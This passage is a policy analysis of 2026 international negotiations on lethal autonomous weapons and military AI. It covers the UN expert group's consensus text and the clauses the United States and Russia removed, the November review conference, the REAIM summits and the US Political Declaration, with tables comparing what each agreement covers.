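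According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply. It lost several clauses shortly before adoption. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three unnamed people, that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They worked behind closed doors after officials had asked civil society observers to leave.

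A day earlier, the Dutch chair had removed an important paragraph that covered, among other things, the manufacture of autonomous weapons. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum, while France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it.

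| Clause | Who removed or weakened it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on manufacture | The chair, after objections from unnamed delegations | UN transcript |
| Predictability and reliability | The United States and Russia | Human Rights Watch and the Washington Post |
| Ethical considerations | The United States and Russia | Human Rights Watch and the Washington Post |
| Explainability and traceability | States including the United States and Russia | Human Rights Watch |
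| Design and development, and law other than the law of war | States including the United States and Russia | Human Rights Watch |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | The United States and Russia | The Washington Post's unnamed sources and documents |

Neither government answered the newspaper's questions about the changes. There is a reasonable argument for some of them. The chair acknowledged that one paragraph contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed in the law of war. "Predictable", for example, could mean that a drone never surprises its users or that it picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 flights. But negotiators could have defined the word instead of deleting it. Removing traceability is harder to defend, because without it investigators can't tell whether an officer or the software caused a mistake.

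Russia explained its general position a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, believed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

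The definition may prove more useful than the remaining clauses around it. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding a few hours before adoption that a system counts because of what it can do, rather than its purpose or main function. On this reading, a drone that can complete an attack alone would count even if an army always keeps an operator in charge, whereas the American directive would class that drone by its intended use.

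The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked, not a general class of objects. Like the American directive, this definition doesn't cover what happens if a chosen formation scatters.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a treaty.

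### The review conference in November

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Their effort failed, and early on 21 November the conference gave government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument.

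The conference president told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The conference committed no one to a treaty, but the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

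About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, whereas the American delegation had sought a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays that report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine, China and Iran supported, or were willing to support, a new protocol.

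Several of the richest democracies rejected a binding limit that China was prepared to discuss, so it isn't always the adversaries who reject limits. China may be giving up little, though. Its 2022 working paper for the talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons partly as ones that humans cannot stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ban drafted that way would not cover most autonomous weapons now in development.

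Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They have enough support, since 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution in October that called for negotiations. A treaty made this way could be stricter, because no opponent could veto it, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out. It would then restrain the democracies that joined but not Russia, the adversary they worry about most. Democracies might still join if the treaty allowed automatic defence against missiles and drones, where a one-sided limit would be most dangerous.

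### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The UN text does not cover most of the software that helps people choose targets. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator. Maven and Lavender don't fit that description because a person approves the strike. The UN text no longer includes the clause on reviewing AI-identified targets, which came closest to addressing such systems.

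A separate UN process deals with military AI more broadly. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states and other participants met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal discussions, without negotiating. Human Rights Watch submitted its briefing on targeting software there.

The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, also address military AI in general. China endorsed the declaration of the first summit, in The Hague. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in 2024, but China did not, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed *Pathways to Action*, which was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. The United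 States and China did not sign. Support fell as the texts moved closer to practical requirements for armed forces, although a new American government had also taken office between the second and third summits.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including most NATO members but not Russia or China. The declaration explicitly covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to train staff against automation bias, to let their own defence personnel audit the technology, and to make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage in November 2023.

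The declaration is a political promise, and no outside body checks whether states keep it. The American commitment to it also looks less certain than in 2023, since Washington has declined to sign the latest REAIM text and helped remove traceability from the UN text. The United States could still audit its own systems without wanting a treaty to require it, but its allies can't see whether it does.

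None of these agreements sets specific rules for electronic warfare. The table shows how far their general terms reach.

| Process or agreement | Standing | Decision support | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN text of September 2026 | Consensus text, not binding; possible basis for a treaty | Not if a person approves each target | Armed systems that pick emitters to attack; probably not ordinary jammers |
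| Exchanges under resolution 80/58 | Discussion only | Yes | By implication |
| REAIM texts | Not binding; fewer signatures in 2026 than in 2024 | Yes | By implication |
| Political Declaration | Not binding; no outside checks | Yes, explicitly | By implication |
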